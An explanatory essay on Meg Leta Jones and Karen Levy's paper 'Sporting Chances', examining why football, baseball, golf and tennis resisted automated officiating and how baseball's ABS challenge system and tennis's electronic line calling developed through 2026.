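# Jones and Levy's "Sporting Chances": Robot Referees and Automated Enforcement

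## What do Jones and Levy argue?

*Sporting Chances: Robot Referees and the Automation of Enforcement* (2018), by the American law and technology scholars Meg Leta Jones and Karen Levy, is a paper about why professional sports have resisted automated officiating. Jones and Levy compare American football, baseball, golf and tennis. They find strong opposition to automated systems in each sport and explain it by six values that imperfect enforcement serves: drama, adversity, custom, integrity, humanity and dignity. Jones works in Georgetown University's Communication, Culture, and Technology programme and has written on the right to have a person involved in an automated decision (a "human in the loop"). Levy, at Cornell University, wrote *Data Driven* (2022), a book on the surveillance of truck drivers.

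The paper took eight years to reach print. Jones and Levy brought a version to We Robot, an annual conference on robots and law, held at Yale on 31 March and 1 April 2017. Later that year they presented their results to the Society for Social Studies of Science, and Jones discussed them in Popular Science's *Before trying robot judges, let's learn from robot referees*. A manuscript dated 29 November 2018 went up on SSRN, a repository for working papers, the following month, and they last revised it there in September 2021. Edward Elgar published the paper in May 2025 as chapter 8 of *Robot Law: Volume II*, edited by Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Kristen Thomasen. The dates matter for reading the argument because Jones and Levy first worked it out when baseball's robot umpire was still only a prospect. Major League Baseball (MLB) first tried an automated strike zone in July 2019, according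 to *Inside Baseball* by Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), a study that Levy co-wrote.

### The puzzle

Automated enforcement means using a machine to detect that someone broke a rule, to decide the consequence, or both. Jones and Levy give four reasons why sport looks like the easiest place to do it: the rules are well established, people at least say they want accurate calls, everybody knows that human officials err, and the technology is within reach. If any of these were missing, resistance to automation would be easy to explain. A league with unsettled rules would not know what to program, and a league offered a machine worse than its umpires would have good reason to decline it. When all four hold, a sport that keeps its human officials seems to be choosing to have more mistakes than necessary.

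The resistance is to machines "as substitutes for human judgment" rather than to technology in general. Football embraced instant replay, as Popular Science noted, and the referee still makes the decision with help from the video.

Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, disputes that the rules are settled in baseball, where the plate umpire must judge whether a pitch that the batter let go passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. Tallarita calls this "an inherently interpretive practice", shaped by shared habits and unwritten principles as well as by the rulebook. A similar point came up at We Robot in 2017. A law student who reported on the discussion in the University of Ottawa's *The current and emerging legal, social, and ethical issues from robotics* gives the example of a game in which one team leads by 20 runs, where a good umpire will enlarge the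 zone to get everyone home sooner. If good umpires do this, some of the apparent resistance to accuracy is really disagreement about what an accurate call would be.

The evidence of human error depends on how the strike zone is defined. Wang and colleagues report that the website Umpire Scorecards put individual umpires' accuracy in 2025 at between 91% and 96%. But the strike zone is a flat plane in the pitch data that MLB publishes and a solid box in the rulebook, so an umpire can be wrong by one and right by the other. Jones and Levy's wording leaves some room for this, since they write that sports "might seem" clear contexts for automation and that accuracy is "ostensibly" valued.

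An older legal debate lies behind the puzzle. It concerns perfect enforcement, the ideal, or the threat, of catching and penalising every breach of a rule. One much-discussed example is an interlock that stops a car from starting when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. Wang and colleagues summarise legal scholars' reasons for hesitating over such measures: disobedience is sometimes productive, emergencies call for human judgment, and much of social and economic life depends on routine rule-breaking. Perfect enforcement is distinct from automated enforcement, though the two are easily confused. Many speed cameras ignore drivers who are only slightly over the limit, so automated enforcement can be lenient, and a large enough force of zealous traffic officers could come close to perfect enforcement without automation.

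### Four cases and what they can show

Jones and Levy use case studies. For each sport, they examine how people received an officiating technology or a proposal for one: automated line calls in tennis, instant replay in football, new ways of catching infractions in golf, and the automated strike zone in baseball.

Jones and Levy chose sport because the public has strong opinions about it and can defend them. People are "really, really good at talking about it", Jones told Popular Science. Jones studies technologies such as traffic-light cameras, police body cameras and courtroom software, and had found it tricky to learn how the same public feels about those. In *Million Eyes on the "Robot Umps"* (2025), a position paper Levy co-wrote, Kamino, Wen-Yi and colleagues point out that far more people have argued over an umpire's call than have presided over a criminal hearing. They suggest that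 the public's intuitions about machines in sport may therefore be better informed as well as better expressed. That is plausible, but fluency is weak evidence of it, because a fan can give a polished reason for a preference that is mostly habit.

Controversies are useful for this kind of work because they push people to state reasons they normally leave unsaid. Comparing four sports also shows which reasons are shared by golfers and football crowds, and which are specific to one sport. A few well-documented cases are enough to refute the view that a sport will adopt whichever system makes the fewest errors.

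Jones and Levy did not survey the public, so they cannot say what share of fans cares about drama, or whether the people who argue loudest speak for the rest. Nor did they compare the same competition with and without a machine, which makes it hard to separate the six values from other causes such as cost, inertia or officials' interest in keeping their jobs. They seem to have known that culture was only part of the explanation. According to the student report from the University of Ottawa, they concluded that "cultural and market incentives" together drive each sport's choices. All four sports put up resistance, so comparing them shows little about what distinguishes them from a sport that would have put up none. The paper also leaves out soccer, as the legal scholar Michael Madison observes in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal writing.

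Levy's later baseball research shows what other methods add. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Wang and colleagues interviewed seven MLB executives and 11 fans, watched games that used the automated system, attended umpires' training camps and did research in the archives of the Baseball Hall of Fame. The executives could explain particular decisions. For example, the league stopped setting the strike zone by each batter's stance partly because the data were unreliable. A study of public controversy would not easily have uncovered that reason. However, the researchers found the 11 fans through their own acquaintances, so this group cannot represent fans in general. Measuring what proportion of fans hold a view requires polling like MLB's in 2024.

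### The sporting chance and its six values

Jones and Levy use "sporting chance" to mean the "imperfect, human-dependent enforcement" that these sports have preferred to full automation. In everyday English the phrase means a fair prospect of success, and the student who heard the paper discussed at Yale understood it in nearly that way. On this account, rules in sport are not meant to be absolute, and athletes should have some room to influence how officials apply them. A well-known example is pitch framing in baseball, in which the catcher makes small body movements as a borderline pitch arrives so that the umpire will see a strike. Wang and colleagues found that baseball people regard this as an art, though an outsider might call it cheating.

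Both parts of the definition, the imperfection and the human being, matter because some of the six values depend on mistakes, or at least doubt, while others depend on having a person on the field, whether or not that person errs. A camera that missed one offence in twenty at random would be imperfect, but no catcher could influence it and no manager could argue with it.

Jones and Levy's abstract lists the values without explaining them. Jones's interview remarks give a fair idea of what they mean by drama, adversity and integrity, and some idea of what they mean by humanity. The meanings of custom and dignity have to be inferred, and the baseball examples that follow come from later research.

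Drama is the excitement that a disputed call creates for spectators. Jones counts it, along with adversity, as an important part of the ritual of following a game. Kamino and colleagues describe a familiar scene in baseball: a manager comes out to protest a strike call, the argument escalates, and the umpire ejects the manager. South Korea's professional league has fully automated the strike zone, and such scenes are much rarer there because "it's hard to argue with a robot".

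Adversity appears to mean the same bad call as the competitor experiences it, an undeserved setback to overcome. Spectators admire athletes partly for overcoming such setbacks. Suppose a tennis player loses a point to a wrong line call and has to serve again within seconds. A machine that called the line correctly would remove both the injustice and the test of temperament.

Custom is attachment to a sport's existing way of officiating, including where practice has drifted from the written rule. For example, a curveball that clips the edge of the strike zone as it drops steeply across home plate is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball. An executive told Wang and colleagues that umpires had warned MLB "the dugouts are going to go crazy" if they called such pitches strikes.

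Jones's own example of integrity is golf, where players call their own fouls. Checking them by video during play would "take away the honesty, the gentlemanliness of the golfer", and even change "what a golfer is". Integrity here means both the honesty of the individual player and the wholeness of a game that relies on it. The word can also mean the credibility of the calls, which is how MLB's officials tend to use it, and in that sense integrity can be just as good a reason to use the machine.

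Humanity here means the interest people take in seeing other people act, judge and fail. "People enjoy watching humans be humans," Jones said. Kamino and colleagues note that an umpire who blunders can admit it and apologise to the players, and they ask what a machine could do in the same position.

Dignity is the least documented of the six. It probably means the standing of the people whom the machine checks or displaces, which would fit Jones's other work on automation and personhood. In South Korea, the plate umpire now mostly announces the system's decisions. Kamino and colleagues suggest that an umpire in this position can come to seem robot-like to others, which is a loss of standing even if the umpire keeps the job and every call is right.

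These values overlap. Golf's self-policing could count under integrity, custom or dignity, and an argument with the umpire falls under both drama and humanity. The overlap does little harm here, because the list is meant to help people notice what an officiating system does besides reach verdicts, but it would be a problem for anyone trying to measure which value had influenced a particular league.

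### Explaining resistance and defending it

Jones and Levy plainly claim that people opposed robot referees because they care about drama or dignity, which is different from claiming that those people were right. They set out to "describe reasons" why each technology ran into difficulty, and they suggest that the work could also help explain "public attitudes toward automation in other domains". Those attitudes can be worth understanding even if they are mistaken. Calo, who later co-edited the book, gave Popular Science an outside opinion on the research. He similarly saw it as an inquiry into what bothers people about machines that can enforce rules perfectly.

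There are hints of a stronger claim. The phrase "values of imperfect enforcement" suggests that imperfection does some good, whereas "preferences" or "sentiments" would have been more neutral. The student's summary says that athletes "should" have room to influence the rules, but it is a listener's paraphrase of a 2017 draft and therefore weak evidence. Jones's advice in the interview was prudential. Institutions should ask what the essence of an activity is before they automate its rules, and "if you ignore culture, you're going to be sorry". A league could follow that advice and still dismiss its umpires if it decided that the essence of its sport was getting the calls right.

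A defence of the sporting chance would have to weigh the harm it does and identify who is harmed. Jones and Levy don't say in their abstract that they will do this. Drama and humanity, as Jones describes them, largely benefit spectators, while a wrong call harms the competitor who loses the point, the match or the prize money and who never agreed to provide the entertainment. Golf's reliance on honesty also harms competitors, because when one player fails to call a penalty, every rival is left a stroke or two worse off.

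## Why did four sports keep human officials?

By 2018 all four sports were using machines. Football officials reviewed video, tennis let a computer overrule its line judges, baseball graded umpires with pitch-tracking cameras, and golf had officials watching the television broadcast. But a person still made the first call in each sport. The reasons people gave for not automating further include several of Jones and Levy's six values, as well as delay, cost and unreliable equipment.

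Much of the pressure for change came from television, which showed huge audiences the officials' mistakes. The sociologist Harry Collins makes this point in a 2010 paper, summarised on Cardiff University's web page *Hawk Eye Debate*. Only the players and sometimes the crowd used to question an umpire, but now anyone with a television can, often with good reason. Collins argues that justice on the field is different from accuracy, and that restrained use of technology serves justice best.

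Jones and Levy do not say in their abstract which values apply to which sport, and in the Popular Science interview Jones does so only for golf. Readers can only infer the values for football, baseball and tennis from what people in those sports said and did.

### Football

Instant replay in the National Football League (NFL) has mostly dealt with rulings about position, such as whether a receiver's foot landed inside the boundary or whether the ball crossed the goal line. It has less often dealt with rulings about conduct, such as whether a defender illegally hindered a receiver. Oldfather and Fernholz (2009) explain in *Comparative Procedure on a Sunday Afternoon* that fouls such as holding call for judgment, so a reviewer would merely replace one official's opinion with another's.

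NFL owners first adopted replay in 1986, for one year at a time. According to the league's *History of Instant Replay*, an official in a stadium booth watched the broadcast on two nine-inch monitors and started most of the reviews, and coaches had no say. That October a booth official radioed "Pass incomplete" to the field, the umpire heard "Pass is complete", and the Raiders kept a touchdown in a game they won by seven points.

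Some people objected even when replay worked. In November 1989 the Chicago Bears were about to beat the Green Bay Packers because the officials had disallowed a late Packers touchdown. After four minutes of review the booth official reversed the ruling, and the Packers won 14–13. Oldfather and Fernholz consider the reversal correct, but Ron Rivera of the Bears was furious and said, "We might as well just put robots in the football game". His objection is close to what Jones and Levy mean by humanity. But his team would have won if the original ruling had stood, so it is hard to know how much of his complaint was principle. According to the NFL's *Instant Replay*, other opponents thought replay reduced the game's purity, an objection that sounds more like custom.

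The owners let replay lapse in March 1992, mostly for practical reasons. Reviews delayed games, and the league concluded that nine of the 90 reversals in 1991 were wrong. Television executives also disliked having their pictures used as evidence. The vote is weak evidence of what the sport as a whole wanted, because renewal needed 21 of 28 votes and eight owners could block it. Replay had won renewal in 1987 with exactly 21 votes.

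After several conspicuous errors in the 1998 season, the owners voted 28 to 3 to bring replay back. This time they gave coaches control of it for most of the game. A coach who disputes a ruling throws a red flag before the next play. Each team has two challenges, and it loses a timeout, one of the few pauses it may call, if a challenge fails. Since 2004 a coach who wins both challenges has received a third. In the last two minutes of each half, when coaches are busy with tactics, an official in the booth starts the reviews. Under a later version of the rule, printed in the Oakland Raiders' *NFL adopts changes to instant replay review system*, the booth official also starts a review of any score or interception.

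NFL reviewers reversed 12.6% of the rulings they examined between 1986 and 1991, 29% in 1999 and 49% in 2018. Better cameras must explain some of the rise, but the penalty for a failed challenge probably matters too, since it discourages coaches from disputing a call when they merely hope it was wrong. Oldfather and Fernholz see another advantage in the challenge system, which gives teams a say that the first system didn't. People accept a procedure more readily when they have a say in it. Jones and Levy don't include having a say among their six values, but the NFL's experience suggests that it belongs there.

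For years the referee could reverse a ruling only on "indisputable visual evidence"; the version the Raiders printed requires "clear and obvious visual evidence". Under either wording, video corrects only obvious mistakes, and the official's original call decides doubtful plays. Suppose a receiver scoops up a ball near the ground and no camera angle shows whether it touched the grass. The call on the field stands, whether it was a catch or an incompletion.

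Oldfather and Fernholz suggest that this deference and the cap on challenges spare officials embarrassment, which is a fair example of protecting their dignity. Even so, in 2017 the NFL moved the final decision from the referee to senior officiating staff in New York, leaving the referee to announce it.

### Baseball

Baseball's written strike zone is 17 inches wide, the same as home plate. It runs from the hollow below the batter's kneecap up to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured as the batter prepares to swing. If any part of the ball passes through any part of the zone, the pitch is a strike. The plate umpire judges this about 150 times a game from a crouch behind the catcher.

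Umpires have never called quite that zone. They tend to shrink it when the batter has two strikes, one short of being out, and enlarge it when the pitcher has thrown three balls, one short of sending the batter to first base. A borderline pitch is therefore less likely to end the batter's turn. The best evidence comes from South Korea, whose top league began using a machine to call balls and strikes in 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, analyse more than a million pitches from before and after the change. They find that the machine eliminated both the effect of the count of balls and strikes on calls and the value of pitch framing.

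So human umpires in Korea had been following patterns that weren't in the written rules. This may be a custom, and the reluctance to end a batter's turn on a close pitch arguably makes the game more dramatic. It could just as well be an unconscious bias that umpires would be glad to lose.

MLB could measure the gap long before it tried to close it. In 2001 it began installing QuesTec, a camera system that recorded where pitches crossed the plate, in some of its ballparks. The league used the data only after games, to grade the umpires. The umpires' union and some pitchers fought the system. In 2003 Curt Schilling of the Arizona Diamondbacks smashed one of the cameras, complaining that umpires were changing their calls to suit the machine. From 2009 the league used a newer system to grade umpires in every major-league park.

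If Schilling was right, umpires who wanted good grades were already changing their calls to match a machine that had no authority over any pitch. The league kept its umpires but gave them a reason to imitate the machine, which makes it harder to say that baseball had held out against automation.

Baseball was more willing to correct calls elsewhere on the field. In June 2010 Armando Galarraga of the Detroit Tigers was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce wrongly ruled a runner safe. After watching the video, Joyce admitted his mistake and apologised, and Galarraga was gracious about it. Few episodes make a better case for adversity and humanity in sport, yet MLB decided that it did not want another such mistake. *Bad Call*, a book on officiating technology, presents the league's expansion of video replay as the lesson of Galarraga's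 lost game. Since 2014 managers have been able to challenge calls like Joyce's.

The 2014 system left out balls and strikes. A delay of a minute or two is tolerable for a close play at first base, but it would be unbearable if it followed even a tenth of the pitches an umpire judges. Until a machine could call pitches almost at once, practicality and custom both favoured leaving them to the umpire, so the history up to 2018 can't show which of the two explains the policy.

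### Golf

Golf has referees, but too few to follow every player. Under the rules, players are expected to report their own breaches and add the penalty strokes, and each player signs a scorecard at the end of the round. For decades, television viewers also provided an unofficial check by phoning or emailing tournaments about breaches they had spotted. Officials would look at the recording and sometimes impose a penalty.

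The dispute over this reached its height after a penalty against the American golfer Lexi Thompson. On 1 April 2017, in the third round of a major championship in California, Thompson marked her ball on the 17th green, lifted it and put it back about an inch from the right spot. A viewer emailed about it the next day. Thompson was leading the final round when officials told her she had four penalty strokes, two for playing from the wrong place and two for signing a scorecard that left out the first two. She lost in a playoff.

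Tiger Woods objected that same day that viewers at home should not be officials. Another objection is that cameras follow the leaders, so a player far down the field could make the same mistake unseen. The penalty also came a day late, and half of it punished Thompson for omitting a penalty she did not know about. In the penalty's favor, a golfer who replaces the ball in the wrong place may gain a smoother path to the hole, and Thompson's rivals were entitled to have her putt from the right place.

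Golf's two governing bodies, the United States Golf Association and the R&A, responded later that April by telling officials to disregard a breach that shows up on video if the player could not reasonably have seen it with the naked eye. Officials were also to accept a player's reasonable estimate of a spot or distance, even if video later proved it wrong. The naked-eye test addressed cases like Anna Nordqvist's. She lost a playoff for the 2016 US Women's Open after close-up footage showed her club brushing a few grains of sand in a bunker. In December the governing bodies and the main professional tours announced that from January 2018 they would stop considering reports from viewers, have an official monitor the broadcast, and drop the extra scorecard penalty for players unaware of their breach.

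Jones's view that video review during play would change what a golfer is seems to rest on the idea that honesty needs an opportunity for dishonesty. If a camera is sure to catch every breach, confessing to one shows very little about a player's honesty. Golf's reforms only partly support this view. The naked-eye test is good evidence for it, since officials now disregard breaches that certainly happened if no person could have noticed them. But golf also kept the video, and within months of Jones's interview it made watching the broadcast an official's job. Players seem to have minded cameras less than penalties that came late, were applied unequally and were prompted by an email from a stranger.

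### Tennis

In tennis, a ball that touches any part of the line is in. Line judges used to make that call unaided, though the chair umpire could correct them. In 2006, the professional tours began letting players appeal to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that estimates where the ball landed.

Collins and Evans (2008), in *You cannot be serious!*, used a patent application and the company's public statements to work out how Hawk-Eye operates. Several cameras film the ball. Software picks out the pixels that show the ball in each frame and combines the views from different cameras to find its position in three dimensions. It then fits a path through successive positions and calculates where that path meets a computer model of the court.

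The software has to fit a path because the cameras rarely catch the moment of the bounce. Collins and Evans could not find the frame rate used in tennis, but one report gave a rate of 120 frames a second for cricket. At that rate, a 150 mph serve travels nearly two feet between frames. The mark in the animation that spectators see shows where the software calculated that the ball landed.

Tournaments limited players' use of Hawk-Eye. Under the rule that became standard in 2008, a player could make three unsuccessful challenges in a set and one more in a tie-break, with no limit on successful ones. As in football, the limit encouraged players to save their challenges for calls they believed were wrong or for crucial points. Mikhail Youzhny challenged for the second reason against Rafael Nadal in Dubai in 2007. The ball had left a visible mark, and Youzhny, Nadal and the umpire all thought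 it was out. Hawk-Eye estimated that it was in, the umpire had to accept the estimate, and Youzhny won the set.

Collins and Evans object that Hawk-Eye's display hides its measurement error. Hawk-Eye's makers reported a mean error of 3.6 mm but did not publish how widely the errors varied. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, an official called one of Nadal's shots out, Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye put the ball in by 1 mm. Roger Federer, who lost the point, asked the umpire to turn the machine off.

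How likely is it that the ball was really out? Collins and Evans assume for the sake of illustration that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A mean error of 3.6 mm then implies a standard deviation, σ, of about 4.5 mm, and roughly one estimate in 20 is wrong by more than 9 mm. Suppose also that this spread applies to the ball's distance from the edge of the line, and that before the measurement no landing point near the edge was likelier than any other. The chance that a ball measured as d millimetres in was actually out is then

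1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For Nadal's shot, d/σ is 1/4.5, or 0.22, and the answer is about 41%. For a ball measured as 5 mm in it is about 13%, and for one measured as 10 mm in it is about 1%. The display showed the Wimbledon ball as simply in.

The true figures could be better or worse. Collins and Evans suspect that errors are larger along the ball's direction of travel, which would bring the odds on a shot near the baseline closer to even. They also doubt that "in by 1 mm" means much on grass, where the ball is furry and the painted edge is not that sharp. A system could still pass the International Tennis Federation's tests if it measured a ball that landed 4 mm out as 2 mm in.

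Hawk-Eye's makers offered another explanation for the Wimbledon call. They argued that a fast ball can skid as it lands, touching the line and then leaving the ground well beyond it, so that a ball that was just in looks out to everyone. If so, Hawk-Eye was right and human eyes were consistently wrong. But players and umpires had always treated such balls as out, so a machine that corrects this shared error changes the game. Collins and Evans therefore propose that officiating machines should copy people's systematic errors, reduce their random ones, and report a level of confidence with each verdict. This is a careful defence of custom because it preserves a sport's settled habits while still reducing occasional mistakes. A governing body would also have to explain to a player why a ball that touched the line was out.

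Under football's standard of evidence, the original call in Federer's favor would have stood. If tennis had required 95% confidence to overrule a line judge, then on the same assumptions Hawk-Eye would have had to place the ball at least 7.4 mm in. Instead, once a player challenged, Hawk-Eye's estimate was final, however narrow the margin.

Most tournaments still employed line judges in 2018, partly because of the cost of putting cameras on every court they wanted to automate. Drama was probably another reason. Crowds took to clapping in rhythm while the animation ran, and players had to decide under pressure whether to challenge a doubtful call. This ritual began only when tennis introduced the machine, but it still needed a fallible human call to dispute.

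## Have these sports accepted the machines since?

Tennis has accepted the machines almost completely, and they now make nearly all of its line calls. Baseball spent years testing a machine that called every pitch, then settled on one that players can appeal to a few times a game. Football and golf have added cameras but left most decisions to people.

### Baseball's seven years of trials

Baseball began with full automation in July 2019, when the Atlantic League, an independent league that tests rules for MLB, started using the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS). A tracking system called TrackMan classified each pitch as a ball or a strike and sent the call to the plate umpire. The umpire announced it without checking or changing it, as Helberger and Zarouali explain in *‘Voetbal Hoort niet bij Robots’*, a study of Dutch attitudes to automated referees.

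This version applied the rulebook's solid strike zone, and players found it "uncomfortable", particularly when it called strikes on dropping curveballs. MLB then kept changing the zone. Wang and colleagues report that the league widened it from 17 to 19 inches in 2020 and narrowed it again in 2023. The league set the top of the zone at 56% of the batter's height in 2021 and 51% in 2022, tied it to the batter's stance in 2023, and settled on 53.5% of height in 2024. In 2021 it also replaced the solid box with a flat plane, which it later moved to the middle of home plate.

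Some of these changes had technical causes. The rulebook sets the top of the zone partly by the batter's shoulders, but the tracking system had no measuring point between the hip and the shoulder. Other changes were meant to make games more entertaining. MLB wanted dimensions that would reduce both strikeouts and walks, so that batters would put more balls into play. But when it shrank the zone to cut strikeouts, walks went up. MLB settled on a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling, which produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing.

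Wang and colleagues conclude that even an apparently clear rule needed a long translation process before a machine could apply it. They also conclude that the machine is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. That is right for any pitch a player challenges, since nobody can appeal from ABS to the rulebook, but it is less convincing for the great majority of pitches, which go unchallenged.

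The finding also weakens the puzzle that Jones and Levy started from. They assumed that the rules were well established and the technology within reach. Levy and Wang later found that neither was quite true of baseball in 2018, so part of what looked like resistance may have been because the rules and technology weren't ready. They identify four influences behind ABS: technical feasibility, economic interest, "integrity and stability", and gamesmanship. The last two are close to custom and the sporting chance, but the first two have no counterpart among the six values. In Levy's other baseball paper, Kamino and colleagues propose studying how automation shifts power among umpires, players and coaches. They also ask whether a robot umpire should have a body, so that frustrated people have something to direct their anger at.

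While adjusting the zone, MLB also tested how much to rely on automation. According to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*, the league first tried challenges in the low-level Florida State League in 2022. In 2023 and 2024 it tested both challenges and full automation in Triple-A, the level just below the majors, and by the end of 2024 it had put full automation aside.

MLB's 2024 survey, which Wang and colleagues report, shows how unpopular full automation was:

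| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire calls, with challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire makes every call | 38% | 30% |
| Machine makes every call | 8% | 23% |

More people in both groups wanted no machine than wanted the machine to call every pitch. But 62% of players and coaches and 70% of fans chose an option with some role for ABS, so the survey is poor evidence that either group opposes machines in general. In September 2025 a committee of club officials, players and one umpire approved the challenge system for the 2026 season.

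### How a challenge works

The plate umpire still calls every pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call by immediately tapping their cap or helmet. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, managers, coaches and other players may not take part. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when ABS upholds the umpire's call. A team with none left gets one at the start of each extra inning. The stadium screen shows an animation of the pitch, and the ruling is final. Challenges took 13.8 seconds on average in the 2025 preseason games, which largely resolves the old worry about delay.

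The machine's zone is an upright rectangle at the midpoint of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, and it runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height without cleats. For a batter who is 6 feet (72 inches) tall:

- bottom = 0.27 × 72 = 19.4 inches above the ground
- top = 0.535 × 72 = 38.5 inches above the ground

A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches this rectangle. A baseball's radius is about 1.45 inches, so the centre of the ball can be as low as 18 inches or as high as 40 and the pitch will still be a strike. The batter can no longer shrink the zone by crouching. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that a player with a low crouch will face a larger zone under ABS than he is used to.

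The animation shows the ball touching or missing the zone, with no margin of error, much as Hawk-Eye's display does in tennis. One fan told Wang and colleagues that it could "see a single seam clip the zone". League officials said in 2025 that the median error was 0.17 inches and that they were 99% confident of being within 0.48 inches. Both figures roughly fit a standard deviation of 0.15 inches if the errors follow a bell curve in each direction. A pitch that ABS measures as touching the zone by a tenth of an inch would then have about a 25% chance of having missed it, by the same reasoning as for Nadal's shot at Wimbledon.

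Players have to decide within a second or two whether a challenge is worth the risk. Let G be the benefit of reversing this call, V the value of keeping the challenge for later, and p the chance that the umpire was wrong. A player who challenges has a chance p of gaining G and keeping V, while a player who doesn't challenge simply keeps V. So a challenge pays when

p > V / (G + V).

If reversing the call is worth three times as much as saving the challenge, a player should challenge whenever the chance of success is better than one in four.

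A serious error can still stand if nobody challenges it. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026), a paper on challenge strategy, gives an example from that year. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals was batting in the first inning, with two outs and runners on first and second, when the umpire called a third strike on a pitch that tracking data put outside the zone. The Royals had both challenges left, but Marte didn't use one, and the inning ended. Under full automation, he would have walked.

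MLB has chosen to keep it difficult for players to decide whether to challenge a call. It delays the release of pitch locations to deter teams from misusing them, the Inquirer reports, and the strike-zone box on broadcasts doesn't mark each pitch as a ball or a strike. A league that wanted only to correct as many calls as possible would give players this information. MLB's own guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), promotes the system partly as "a fun new layer of strategy".

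### The first season

Players challenged 10,557 calls in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and ABS overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. By one estimate, challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4. Teams challenged more often in the playoffs, and batters won a larger share of their challenges, the Associated Press reported in *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

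These figures mean that ABS corrected about 2.3 calls a game. At 2025 accuracy rates, an umpire would get roughly 6 to 14 of 150 calls wrong. Even if umpires improved in 2026, most of their mistakes probably stood. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that many of these uncorrected mistakes were not especially close. When a call was wrong by between one and three inches and the team it hurt had a challenge left, batters challenged 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers 31% to 65%.

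The machine also influenced calls that nobody challenged. Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and found that umpires' zone had moved towards the ABS zone by more than earlier trends predicted. For example, when the most common type of fastball missed the zone by up to three inches, umpires called it a strike 25% of the time in 2026, compared with an average of 42% in the previous 11 seasons. But their calls near the edge became no more consistent than the existing trend predicted. After ABS overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust their calls near the same edge for the rest of the game, but the effect had disappeared by the start of their next game. Because MLB introduced challenges and a new definition of the zone in the same year, Lee and colleagues could not determine how much of the overall change came from the threat of correction.

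Under the challenge system, umpires still enlarged or shrank the strike zone according to the count of balls and strikes. This custom was never written into either league's rules, and full automation eliminated it in South Korea. Umpires also used to give established stars at bat a tighter zone than other batters, but that difference narrowed in 2026.

### Tennis removes its line judges

Tennis used challenges for many years before it fully automated line calls, and the threat of review seems to have changed officials' behaviour there too. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could appeal to it, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could measure officials' mistakes with and without review. They compared 109 men's singles matches played without review to 589 played with it, all from the second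 half of the 2000s.

Before the change, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm out. Under review, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm in fell by 4.1 points. So officials became more inclined to call close balls in. Almog and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If a player successfully challenges an "in" call during a rally, the point ends because the ball was out. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so when it is overturned the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can lead to another argument.

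The evidence isn't conclusive. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Total errors within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance. But the study does give a good idea of how many mistakes a challenge system leaves uncorrected. Within that distance, challenges corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls.

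Live electronic calling removes the need for a challenge because the system judges every ball as it lands. The US Open replaced line judges on all but its two largest courts in 2020, partly to limit the number of people on site during the pandemic, and on every court in 2021. The men's tour adopted live calling for its tournaments from 2025, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges the same year. Of the four major championships, only the French Open still used line judges in 2025. It is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that an umpire can inspect.

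The chair umpire remains, and the calls still sound like a line judge's. Kamino and colleagues note that the systems announce "out" and "fault" in recorded human voices.

The system had an embarrassing failure in its first year at Wimbledon. On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball long and the system made no call. Operators had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake, and it missed three balls during that game. The rules allowed the chair umpire to make the call himself, but he had the players replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she later won the match. The organisers apologised and changed the system so that operators could not switch off the tracking in this way, but they did not bring back line judges. The incident suggests that automation can weaken the human backup, since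 an umpire who rarely has to call a line may hesitate when he needs to.

### Football and golf

The NFL still relies on human calls and video review. In 2025 it began using Hawk-Eye cameras to measure whether a team had advanced the ten yards it needs to keep the ball, a job that sideline crews had done with a chain. An official still decides by eye where to put the ball down, so the cameras' precise measurement depends on a human estimate.

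Golfers still report their own breaches, and officials use video as a check. At the 2025 Open Championship, footage appeared to show Shane Lowry's ball moving slightly during a practice swing. Lowry told officials he had not seen it move, but he accepted a two-stroke penalty, partly because he feared people would call him a cheat if he argued. Jones worried that video would take away the golfer's honesty. In this case, video made honesty harder to show, because a player who sincerely disagreed with the footage risked looking dishonest.

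### Was the resistance a passing phase?

Tennis is the best evidence that people adjust to automated officiating. Players and spectators got used to machine review of disputed calls, and tournaments then automated every call. If baseball follows the same path, its 2026 change is a first step toward full automation, and the 2024 survey recorded people's preferences before they had time to adjust.

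Baseball doesn't fit this account, because it had already tried full automation and given it up. Players and coaches had more opportunity than fans to experience it in the minor leagues, but they liked it less. MLB wasn't waiting for better equipment by then either, since the same cameras and strike zone can judge every pitch or only the few that players challenge.

Baseball may instead have chosen challenges because of the values Jones and Levy identified. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that the challenge format preserves pitch framing and adds the skill of deciding when to appeal. Lee and colleagues heard much the same when they asked 32 viewers of a fully automated league what challenges would add, though they recruited these viewers from their personal networks.

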